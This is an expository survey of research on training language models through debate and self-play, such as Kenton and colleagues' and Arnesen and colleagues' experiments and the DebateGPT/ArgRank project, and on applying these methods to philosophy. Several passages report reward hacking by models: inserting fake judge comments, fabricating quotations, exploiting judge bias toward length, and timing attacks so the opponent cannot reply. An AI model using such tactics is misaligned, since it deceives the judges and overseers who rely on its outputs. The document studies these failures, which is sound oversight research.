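where τ is the text that the model wrote in one role, π(τ) is the probability it gave to that text, and R is the reward. The baseline b is usually the average reward of comparable texts, and ∇ log π(τ) is the change in θ that raises the probability of τ fastest. Suppose four critiques of the same solution earn 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 0.375, so training promotes the first critique with weight 0.375 and demotes each of the others with weight 0.125.

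No step in this cycle uses the right answer, so a critique gets the same reward whether it wins by finding an error or by bluffing.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training debaters on verdicts made a judge more accurate. An attempt the year before had found no significant gain. In the 2024 experiment, two copies of a small, eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and each made two speeches.

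The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

The training data came from branching debates. At each of its two turns, the debater in training wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, producing four finished debates. At the end of each debate, the judge gave its confidence in the debater's side. A closing speech's score was that confidence, and an opening speech's score was the average over the two debates that followed from it. This produced three pairs of speeches, with both speeches in a pair defending the same side from the same point in the debate. Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs, and the researchers then repeated the process with the improved model.

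Training raised the probability of the better speech in each pair, and raised it more when the gap in reward was larger. For speeches with rewards r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring the first was σ(7r₀ − 7r₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the judge was 70 per cent confident after the first speech and 50 per cent after the second, the target was σ(1.4), or about 80 per cent.

Self-play raised the model's win rate against versions from other stages of training from 31 to 67 per cent. Judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model rose by four percentage points, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants trained the same way persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36 per cent, but the judge was no more accurate than before.

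Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons why debate did better. A judge who hears both sides can notice that one has far stronger evidence. Having both sides in a single transcript lets the judge compare them directly. And shallow tricks work less well when the model trains against an opponent.

They could partly separate these reasons by changing what the judge read. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent when its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, were combined, and to 75 per cent when it read both consultants' speeches together. With full debate it was 77 per cent. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge reading both sides, and at most two points came from debaters answering each other or having trained against an opponent. Verdicts were equally accurate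 in debates with only one speech per side, where neither debater could reply. The 2018 proposal predicted the opposite, since debate was mainly supposed to help by having a debater expose flaws the judge had missed.

Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The final debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before self-play. The final consultant quoted about 70 per cent fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters' success also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge.

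The debaters' rewards never depended on the answer key. The researchers used known answers to choose which answers the debaters would defend and to measure accuracy. But the story also determined which answer was correct, and the model learned to show the judge more of it. That can't help in a dispute like Newcomb's problem, where no text settles the answer.

### Whether debate prevents reward hacking

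In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob had no information that the judge lacked. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 66 per cent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

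The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training. In one, Alice trained alone, and the judge voted on her solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program rewarded Alice when her final answer matched the known one, which showed roughly how well the model could do with a perfect signal. In the debate and Alice-only runs, known answers never affected the rewards. The researchers used them only to measure how often Alice was right and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They defined reward hacking as a decline in the match between verdicts and truth.

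Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. She also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

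With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and so did Alice's answers. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

| Training signal | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods, but that percentage is uncertain because the 77.3 comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without the answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its accuracy is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment. This is an advantage for a subject like philosophy, provided the stability does not depend on the subject being mathematics.

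That is uncertain, partly because preliminary runs without a word limit failed. Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but the researchers think that hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training without such restrictions. They also warn that a short critique may be unable to explain a subtle error. This could be a problem in philosophy, where the important objection might need 1,500 words.

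Even with a limit, Bob did not become an honest critic. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. He learned to usefully point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles earned him a vote or two but seldom a majority, presumably because the judge could see that they didn't affect the answer. Such quibbles would be harder to dismiss in a philosophical debate, as with the two-boxer's two senses of "better".

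Results got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy on new problems as the normal judge did without a reply. But Alice's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the arguments more honest.

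A side experiment suggests why models learn to persuade a judge more easily than they learn to persuade it of the truth. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, training on known answers worked much less well on new problems, but skill at pleasing the judge carried over better. They attribute this to mathematical skills often being specific to a question, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question. Training on thousands of philosophical debates could similarly produce a general skill at winning and little general skill at philosophy.

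In the other experiment, Bob trained on known answers against a fixed Alice. He learned to do well when he only had to say whether her solution was right, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. The 2018 proposal depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one, but here a model that could learn to recognise a wrong solution still had trouble convincing the judge.

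### When most verdicts are wrong but the answers improve

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of another team that trained debaters the same year. That team used an open model, Qwen3-30B, on the harder problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it, either once, or twice with a reply from the proposer in between. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, in some runs and a copy of the debaters' model in others. For comparison, the team also trained a proposer with no critic and one rewarded using the known answers.

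The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate performed between the two comparison methods, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge's verdicts were nearly perfect from the start. The results come from a single random seed, and the team warned against reading much into the differences. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B had almost mastered these problems before training, and that the team had artificially weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

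In the longer debates, though, the verdicts got worse. After about 50 rounds of training, the weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge kept rejecting good work, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose nine in ten solutions are right, and the judge accepts 30 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdict is then wrong 64 per cent of the time, but a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours right solutions. Improvement would stop only if the critic persuaded the judge to reject right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

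A philosophical win condition therefore only has to make debaters more likely to win when they are right, even if judges are wrong most of the time. This is a weaker requirement, but it is no easier to check without known answers. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of one-boxers' arguments and 10 per cent of two-boxers', training will produce one-boxers. The rewards would be the same whether the difference came from the strength of the arguments or from the judge's prior opinion.

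### Games and programs that keep the score

When a program decides who has won, a model can't improve by misleading the judge. But a program can only score tasks like board games and computer code, so the important question is whether skill at those improves a model's reasoning on other tasks.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides, and the game program gave the winner +1 and the loser −1. The training included no mathematics problems, but the researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model previously trained only to predict text, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training the same model to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7 per cent.

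The gains were much smaller for models that had already had further training. A version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions went from 23.9 to 25.9 per cent, and a model trained on reasoning went from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent. The games may mostly have taught the models without that training to reason carefully before answering, which the others had already learned.

The experiment also shows why the opponent should improve. Against a fixed opponent, a version of Gemini, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its scores on the other tests improved less than in self-play, because it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play its win rate stayed between 50 and 53 per cent because its opponent improved as fast as it did. A judge in debate training is more like the fixed opponent, because it stays the same for the whole run and the debaters have time to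 find its weaknesses.

Self-play can also fail for technical reasons. The two sides of a game often have unequal chances of winning, for instance because moving first is an advantage, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate baseline for each side. Without separate baselines, the models stopped reasoning, and their private notes shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, extended this method by having language models invent the games. An engineer model wrote the code for each new game from a description, and a model from a different company's family wrote it again without seeing the first version. If the two programs ever disagreed about who had won, the researchers discarded the game. This gave them 26 new games, plus hundreds of variants. Models first learned to imitate a stronger model's play and then trained by self-play. Their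 average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning were:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Mistral Nemo scored 53.7 per cent when trained on ordinary reasoning data instead of the same amount of game data, well above its score with games. The other three models scored about two or three points higher with games, even though the games needed no answer key. With Qwen3-4B and a fixed amount of data, increasing the kinds of game from four to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

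The gains were also uneven. Imitating the games improved Qwen3-4B's scores by 28.5 points on logical deduction, 18.9 on tracking changing situations, 13.2 on mathematics and only 6.7 on knowledge. This pattern seems to fit skills learned from games, where a player must work out what follows from the rules and remember where everything is.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the game and has one model both propose small programming tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the task makes sense and the solution is right. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails, which steers it towards tasks that are hard but possible.

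Two seven-billion-parameter models trained this way improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics, although they practised only on code. Models trained on expert-written programming problems improved on mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. Larger models gained more. Zhao and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that used a learned model's verdicts as the reward, which the system in training could learn to exploit.

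*Stratagem* (2026) argues, however, that ordinary self-play on games teaches rules of thumb that don't work outside the game, because the model learns only from the final result. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model adapted during play and reasoned in ways that apply more broadly. Selecting these games requires more information than the score, which shows only who won. The paper reports strong gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

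These studies all got their training signal from a program and measured transfer on questions with known answers. They therefore show that training on one checkable skill can improve others, which was already the most plausible part of Shulman's plan. A model that improves at logical deduction will probably be better at noticing that a premise doesn't support a conclusion, but these results give no reason to expect it to be better at judging whether the premise is true.

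### What self-play converges to

Training models on philosophical debate through self-play would require a guarantee that they converge to a sensible strategy. Two-player zero-sum games have such a guarantee, which *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) traces to John von Neumann's 1928 work. In these games, sound self-play methods approach a minimax equilibrium, in which each side plays so that its worst result is as good as possible. In a balanced game, a player who does this will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

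*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how debaters could reach an equilibrium when they can say almost anything. It measures learning by regret. If a debater wins 480 of 1,000 debates but would have won 520 by making the best single argument every time against the same opponents, her regret is 40. If each debater's regret grows more slowly than the number of debates, the average regret per debate shrinks towards zero, and their play approaches an equilibrium in which neither could do better by committing to one argument in advance.

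The number of possible arguments makes this difficult. If a response consists of 300 yes-or-no choices, there are N = 2³⁰⁰ possible responses. A debater who can only look up the best reply to what the opponent has done so far may have regret of the order of √N, a number with 46 digits. But if she adds random noise before choosing the best reply, her choices become less predictable and her regret is only of the order of √(T ln N), where T is the number of debates. After 10,000 debates that is about 1,400, or 0.14 per debate, ignoring a constant factor.

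The result treats finding the best reply as a single step, however hard it is, but a real language model finds only good replies. Chen and colleagues tested the idea in small debate experiments with known answers, and adding noise improved the outcome in some of them. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same kind of convergence in their runs by matching early versions of Alice against late versions of Bob, and the reverse. Both had improved and then levelled off, without cycling between strategies as rock-paper-scissors players might. But this equilibrium is specific to the game of persuading one particular judge, so a debater who can't be beaten in front of that judge may still be wrong.

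The guarantee also fails when players need one another's cooperation. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for Europe and need tacit allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) introduces DORA, an agent that learned this version by self-play without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, an agent trained on human play lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA playing against six agents trained on human play did no better than average.

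Both groups had found ways of playing that worked well among themselves. Driving is a simpler example. If everyone drives on the left, driving on the left is best, and the same is true of the right, so a program that trained only with its own copies might settle on either. It would drive perfectly with its copies but crash into people who had settled on the other side. More training with its copies would not help, because it makes no mistakes when driving with them. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the full game may have many equilibria, some very different from human conventions. Self-play does work in some games with more than two players, such as six-player poker, but those games are almost purely competitive.

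In the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues responded by keeping self-play close to the way people play. They explain that a program trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not use English. An agent can't discover that its play is unfamiliar to people by playing copies of itself, so they tested two versions of their new agent in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts.

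### Debaters who share the judge's blind spots

The difficulty with Diplomacy doesn't arise between Alice and Bob, since they compete for a fixed total reward, but it does arise between the debaters and judge as a group and everyone else. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. If all three share a mistaken belief, Alice can rely on it, Bob won't notice it, and the judge will accept it. No debater loses because of the mistake, so training doesn't penalize it. In Go, a bad move that both copies overrate still leads to lost games, because the rules determine the winner regardless of how the copies rate the move.

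Even a debater who noticed the mistake would learn not to mention it. In the 2025 study of moral dilemmas by Carro and colleagues, all four models sided with the law whenever keeping a promise required breaking the law. Suppose models like these train on each other's debates, with a similar judge. In early debates, Bob might sometimes argue that a promise to a dying friend matters more than a minor regulation. The judge would usually reject this argument, so training would lead Bob to make it less often and eventually stop. The final debates might look unanimous even though nobody had answered the objection.

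A person who took promises more seriously would then be like the one agent trained on human games, playing against six copies of DORA. She would lose almost every debate in front of that judge, and we would learn nothing about promises from her losses. The debaters might do no better than average in front of people who don't share their assumptions.

Keeping debaters close to human argument, as Bakhtin and colleagues kept their agents close to human play, would make the debates easier for people to judge and would suit Carlsmith's aim of human-like philosophy. But the debaters would probably inherit human blind spots, which would limit how far they could surpass human philosophers.

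An easier safeguard is to show the debates to a judge that had no part in the training. Arnesen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and found that the consultants' success depended much more on the original judge than the debaters' did. But both judges were OpenAI models, so the 0.98 correlation between the debaters' results with the two judges can't rule out weaknesses that the judges share. Models from another company would be a better test, and people from several philosophical traditions would be better still, although they might disagree for reasons unrelated to the debaters.

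## Attempts to apply argument games to philosophy

Researchers could tell when debate training on mathematics went wrong because they had an answer key. A few people have tried similar methods on philosophy, which has no answer key. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt. They replaced the judge with a formula, ArgRank, and trained a language model, DebateGPT, to argue against itself for a high score. They treat the search for truth as a search for positions that no coherent opponent can undermine.

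### How ArgRank scores a debate

ArgRank builds on Dung's networks of arguments. In Dung's theory, one argument either attacks another or doesn't, and a set of arguments either includes an argument or leaves it out. Bricman and colleagues wanted degrees of both, so that training could reward slight improvements. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how far each statement in the debate supports every other statement. For this they use a natural language inference model, a program that classifies pairs of sentences. It gives a score E for "the first sentence implies the second" and a score C for "the first contradicts the second". ArgRank combines them into a weight w = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(C)). A weight near 1 means strong support, a weight near 0 means a strong attack, and 0.5 is neutral. If E is 2 and C is 0, the weight is about 0.88.
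2. Rank the statements with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Here, every statement starts with the same rating and repeatedly passes most of it on to the others, in proportion to the weights, until the ratings stop changing.
3. Average the ratings of each side's statements and rescale the averages so that they add up to 1.

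Suppose a one-boxer has made two statements about Newcomb's problem and a two-boxer has made one:

- O1: People who take only the closed box usually leave with $1,000,000.
- O2: It is rational to take only the closed box.
- T: Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more.

Suppose also that the inference model produces these weights:

| From | To O1 | To O2 | To T |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | – | 0.9 | 0.3 |
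| O2 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |

O1 gives O2 three times as much as it gives T, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. In the usual version of PageRank, each statement passes on 85 per cent of its rating, and all the statements share the remaining 15 per cent equally, which is 0.05 each. The rating of T must therefore satisfy

r(T) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.25 × r(O1) + 0.5 × r(O2))

and O1 and O2 have similar equations. The solution is 0.375 for O1, 0.348 for O2 and 0.277 for T. The one-boxer's average is 0.361 and the two-boxer's is 0.277, so after rescaling the one-boxer wins by 57 per cent to 43.

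The two-boxer will reply that O1 has no bearing on what is rational. If the inference model accordingly gave O1 a neutral weight of 0.5 towards both other statements, the result would be exactly 50–50. The one-boxer's win therefore depends entirely on the weights the model assigns to O1's bearing on those statements, which is what the two sides disagree about.

PageRank also loses some information. Web links only count in a page's favour, and PageRank depends on how each page divides its support, not on how much it gives. A statement with a weight of 0.1 towards every other statement therefore has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.9, although the first attacks the others and the second supports them. If each side has made only one statement, each statement gives all its support to the other, and the debate is a tie however strongly they disagree.

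### The judge inside the formula

ArgRank relies on an inference model's judgement of every ordered pair of statements instead of a judge who names the winner. A debate with two sides and six rounds has 12 statements and so requires 132 judgements. The model learned to make them from hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs that people had labelled. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on inference models ties the method to human experience, and they think this makes ArgRank unsuitable for going far beyond what people already know.

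Human labels reflect the labellers' assumptions. In one labelled pair, the statement that a girl in a red coat is making a snow angel is marked as implying that a girl is playing outside in the snow, which follows only because people make snow angels outdoors. That assumption is harmless. But the main question in the mere-addition argument is whether an outcome that adds happy people and harms nobody must be at least as good, and the model's answer would be a number based on whatever its labellers tended to assume.

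The inference model, as a hidden judge, is in one respect worse than an open human judge, who would at least listen to arguments about that assumption. The model processes two sentences at a time, and no later statement can change the weight it has given to an earlier pair. A debater can only add statements that shift the balance of the network.

Bricman and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the human labels. DebateGPT could hold a smaller debate about each pair, with one side arguing that the statements are compatible and the other that they are not. But someone has to score the smaller debates, so the process either continues forever or ends with the same inference model. Alternatively, researchers could look inside a language model for signs of whether it treats a statement as true. The debater's own beliefs would then be the judge, so debater and judge would share all their blind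 spots. Bricman and colleagues have a similar worry that a model which evaluates itself may understand every rival view only in the model's own terms.

### Training DebateGPT

DebateGPT's training data came from an existing language model, which wrote every side of many debates. The number of parties and rounds varied at random. The number of "facts", statements that belong to no party but enter the network like any others, also varied. A party gains rating if the facts support it, so the facts are meant to serve as observations.

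A party's reward depended mostly on its own ArgRank score but could also depend on the other parties' scores. In one example from the paper, a party scores 0.8 and its opponent scores 0.2. The party's own score has a weight of 1.1 and the opponent's has a weight of −0.3, so the reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. The model could read these weights at the top of the transcript, so it could learn when to help an ally and when to attack. Statements that failed some simple checks of form earned nothing. After each batch of debates, training made the model more likely to produce statements like those that had scored well, and the updated model wrote the next batch.

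The researchers expected this to produce something like a lawyer, who makes the best case for whichever client she has. They also expected steady progress for the same reason that AlphaZero improved. An occasional argument better than the model's usual ones would win, and training would make arguments like it more common until they became the norm. But AlphaZero's better moves won games under the rules of Go, while DebateGPT's better arguments only have to score well with ArgRank.

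### Bounded defensibility

A debater can win with a weak position if her opponent is less skilled, so Bricman and colleagues wanted to separate the strength of a position from the skill of the person defending it. They define the defensibility of a position A, written δ(A), as the smallest number d such that a debater with d times the power of A's defender, free to hold any other position, reliably beats that defender. Power is the amount of computation a debater can use multiplied by how efficiently she uses it. "Reliably beats" means that her ArgRank scores are higher over many debates by more than chance would explain.

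If δ(A) is 10, an opponent needs ten times the defender's power to win. If it is 0.1, an opponent with a tenth of the defender's power can win, and if it is infinite, no opponent can. The researchers use slavery as an example. Defeating the arguments for slavery took sustained effort, but those arguments still seem easier to defeat than the view that slavery is wrong.

The definition improves on a single verdict because it allows for a position losing one debate through bad luck or bad advocacy. But it measures how hard an objection is to find, and even a decisive objection, such as Gettier's cases against the old definition of knowledge, can be hard to find.

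Gettier's cases also challenge the formula's assumption that only the ratio between the debaters' powers matters. Suppose a debater needs a certain amount of power to think of such cases. Two weak debaters will both miss them, even if one has ten times the power of the other, and the old definition of knowledge will survive. If both are a thousand times stronger, the opponent will find the cases and win. The ratio is the same in both contests, so the definition has no single defensibility.

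The measure also might not favor one of two opposite views over the other. If equally powerful one-boxers and two-boxers always tied, each side would need extra power to beat the other, so both positions would have a defensibility above 1. One position's defensibility might still be higher, but if ArgRank did the scoring, the difference could come from the inference model's assumptions.

### What the benchmarks found

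Bricman and colleagues tested each part of their system, beginning with the inference models. They used 100 valid arguments and 100 invalid ones that look similar. One valid argument is that the dog barks if it detects an intruder, it is not barking, and so it has not detected one. The invalid counterpart is that the dog barks if it detects an intruder, it has not detected one, and so it is not barking. This does not follow, because the dog may be barking at something else.

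The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, scored a random valid argument above a random invalid one about 70 per cent of the time. The largest, with 304 million, did so about 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers then recombined the parts of the arguments, keeping the logical forms but making some of the content odd, such as a dog that barks only when there is no intruder. On these arguments, all the models performed at about chance. They seem to have responded to whether a conclusion sounded sensible, as people tend to do with syllogisms. The older dialogue games could settle logical validity, and nothing else, without a judge, so ArgRank lost an advantage they had. Current language models would probably do far better on this test, but skill at logic would not be enough to determine whether O1 supports O2.

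The researchers then tested ArgRank itself on 35 debates of about five rounds each, which they had produced with help from ChatGPT. Three members of the team voted on who had won each debate. ArgRank agreed with the majority in 54 per cent of the debates, close to chance. A method from the older literature on formal argument, which applies Dung's grounded extension, agreed in 80 per cent. But to use it, a person has to translate each debate into formal arguments and decide which to prefer when two conflict. For example, if the BBC forecasts a dry day in London and CNN a wet one, someone has to add that the BBC is more trustworthy. The better result therefore relied on more human judgement. Both methods were scored against the opinions of three people, so neither figure shows how often the right side won.

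Finally, the fully trained DebateGPT debated the version from before training and won 59 per cent of 64 debates, which must have been 38. A fair coin tossed 64 times would come up heads at least 38 times about one time in twelve. The researchers also had four sizes of an older language model, GPT-2, debate one another. The largest did best and the smallest worst, though the second largest lost more than the third largest. This suggests that the scoring rewards something larger models do better, perhaps writing coherently, but it doesn't show that they were right more often.

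When Bricman announced the work on a forum, a reader objected that people and AI systems alike could easily win arguments without finding the truth. The reader's main worry was that even if an AI searched honestly for good arguments, whatever the scoring method rewards besides truth would affect which ones it found. Bricman agreed that the early results were poor and said he would drop ArgRank for the more traditional methods, with software translating the debates into formal arguments. This would help with logic, but the software would still need preferences between conflicting arguments.

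The book's last chapter considers how far the approach could go with perfect engineering and unlimited computing power. It divides the account of truth into two claims. The first, that a true statement faces no coherent challenge in the end, follows almost directly from what the researchers mean by a challenge. The second is that a statement with no coherent challenge is true, which means there is a good objection to every falsehood. They show that the second claim is a form of the principle of sufficient reason, the doctrine that there is a reason for everything. They argue that nobody is in a good position to doubt the principle, but admit that this does not prove it, because concluding that it is true from the fact that nobody can refute it would assume the principle itself.

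Even if a claim is true, a search for objections to it may never end. The researchers also see nothing to stop a powerful enough debater from inventing an imaginary world that fits a false claim. They expect a working version to be used to explore arguments rather than settle them, which is a much more modest aim than the training method suggests.

### A philosophy site that reviews itself

*The Unfinishable Map* (Southgate, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write articles about the philosophy of mind for a public website, and other runs of the same agents criticise and revise them. The project involves no contest and no training. Southgate, an independent researcher, spent about four hours a week choosing topics, reading output and adjusting the agents' instructions. In roughly two months the system produced 505 articles at a total cost of about $540.

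The project tries to copy what made AI agents good at programming. A coding agent can run its program against tests, see what fails and try again. Southgate notes that a metaphysical argument has no such tests, so the project uses several kinds of review instead. One reviewer looks for logical gaps and missing objections. Another looks for strengths and missed connections, so that the first doesn't remove everything speculative. A third rewrites weak passages. Other checks compare related articles, and occasionally a model from a different company reads an article and looks up its sources.

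The agents also measure every article against five fixed tenets:

- Consciousness is not reducible to physical processes.
- If it influences the physical world, it does so by biasing quantum events whose outcome is otherwise open.
- It does influence the physical world.
- The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, is false.
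- Simplicity is not a reliable guide to truth when knowledge is incomplete.

The reviews found many real mistakes. Southgate confirmed six citations of papers that do not exist and ten views or quotations credited to the wrong person. Three articles had each called their own subject the deepest mystery on the site. First reviews found an average of 1.39 critical errors per article, and later reviews found 0.37. These are Southgate's own figures, from a paper that was not peer reviewed. They count only errors the reviewers could detect, so the average would fall as those were corrected, even if other kinds of error remained. On one article, the outside model found five significant errors that the site's own reviewers had missed, including a misdescription of the theory the article was about. But only five of the 1,334 reviews came from the outside model.

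Most of these checks resemble the referee's job in an obligatio, and the tenets resemble the positum, the statement the respondent has to uphold until the game ends. The tenets conflict with an argument philosophers sometimes make against physicalism, which imagines a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness. If consciousness affects the physical world, as the tenets require, a being without it would not be physically identical to a person. A reviewer noticed that the site's article on zombies had overlooked this. The reviewer's point was good philosophical work, but the agents could only respond by changing the article, since they may not revise a tenet.

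Southgate says that the checks cannot verify philosophical truth and expects the system to build increasingly elaborate defences if a tenet is untenable. A review may find a strong objection, and the next revision may neutralise it without answering it honestly. The articles would then become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and the system "may become more confidently wrong". Southgate believes the same system would work with any other set of tenets but has not tried it. If Southgate is right, a site committed to the opposite view of the mind would pass its reviews equally well, so passing them supports neither view.

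### Asking experts to score philosophy

Southgate lists formal evaluation by experts as a next step. An essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy gives some idea of what such evaluation would measure. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the judges gave $7,000 to the best of 90 entries and smaller prizes to 13 others. Two of the four judges were academic philosophers. Wei Dai withdrew from the formal judging because of timing.

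The judges' published comments differ a lot, even about the winning essay, in which Rudolf Laine argued that much of wisdom consists of applying past experience rather than working things out on the spot. Bradford Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford, found the essay's central distinction persuasive and nominated it for a top prize. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thought wise judgement had more to do with careful, explicit reasoning, and advised people to read an opposing essay as well. Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on how AI systems make decisions, admired the essay's scholarship but saw no big original idea in it.

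The second prize went to Thane Ruthenis's attempt to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough to automate them. Nguyen and Saad both told readers to approach it very critically, and Nguyen thought it often stated its ideas without arguing for them. She still supported the prize because the ideas were thought-provoking and some might be important if true. This seems a sensible way to judge a competition, but as a training signal it would teach a model to be thought-provoking and give it little incentive to reach correct conclusions. Under Adelstein's ladder, graders mark competence separately from conclusions, and these judges did more or less that.

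Gabriel Recchia's essay "Should we just be building more datasets?" won the fourth prize. Some parts of philosophy have answers that could go into a dataset, because a proof or calculation settles them.

### AI-written proofs in ethics

Several impossibility theorems in population ethics show that no view can satisfy every principle on a list of plausible ones. The mere-addition argument can be put in this form, because nobody can consistently accept all of its premises and deny the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved theorems of this kind from much weaker principles. If someone writes such a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every line, so a program could earn a point for each theorem it proves without any judge.

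The difficulty is that correct theorems are easy to produce if nobody minds whether they are interesting. In one informal trial, a writer asked three sessions of Anthropic's Claude for new impossibility proofs in ethics. The proofs seemed correct on a quick reading, but none was much use:

- One showed that being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid Arrhenius's result. The writer thought this was already obvious, and a reader pointed out that the proof listed a principle it never used.
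- Another concerned views that care both about total welfare and about the people with the worst complaints. Its definition of a complaint did all the work.
- The last claimed that an AI system could not satisfy five reasonable requirements at once. It was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

Three attempts are too few to show much about what a longer search would find, but they do reveal a problem that self-play would have to avoid. A program that earned a point for every valid proof would soon learn to hide the conclusion in the definitions, as happened in the second proof.

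Part of what makes a theorem interesting can be checked. If two theorems reach the same contradiction, and the principles in one follow from the principles in the other but not the reverse, the one with the weaker principles is the stronger result. A scorer could therefore reward a program for weakening the assumptions of a known theorem. This would exclude special cases like the last of Claude's proofs and give self-play a target that gets harder as the program improves. But somebody still has to choose the first list of principles and confirm that the formal versions mean what philosophers mean, and even a perfect proof that the principles contradict each other doesn't show which one to give up.

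### Decision theory with settled answers

Even Newcomb's problem contains questions with settled answers. One is how accurate the predictor must be for people who take one box to earn more on average than people who take both. If it is right with probability p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxers earn more when p is above 0.5005. Two-boxers can accept this calculation.

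In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a collection of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems, including cases in which an agent deals with a close copy of itself. They separated questions that have an uncontroversially correct answer from questions on which decision theorists disagree. The first kind could be used to score a debate or train a model, while answers to the second kind only show what a model tends to think.

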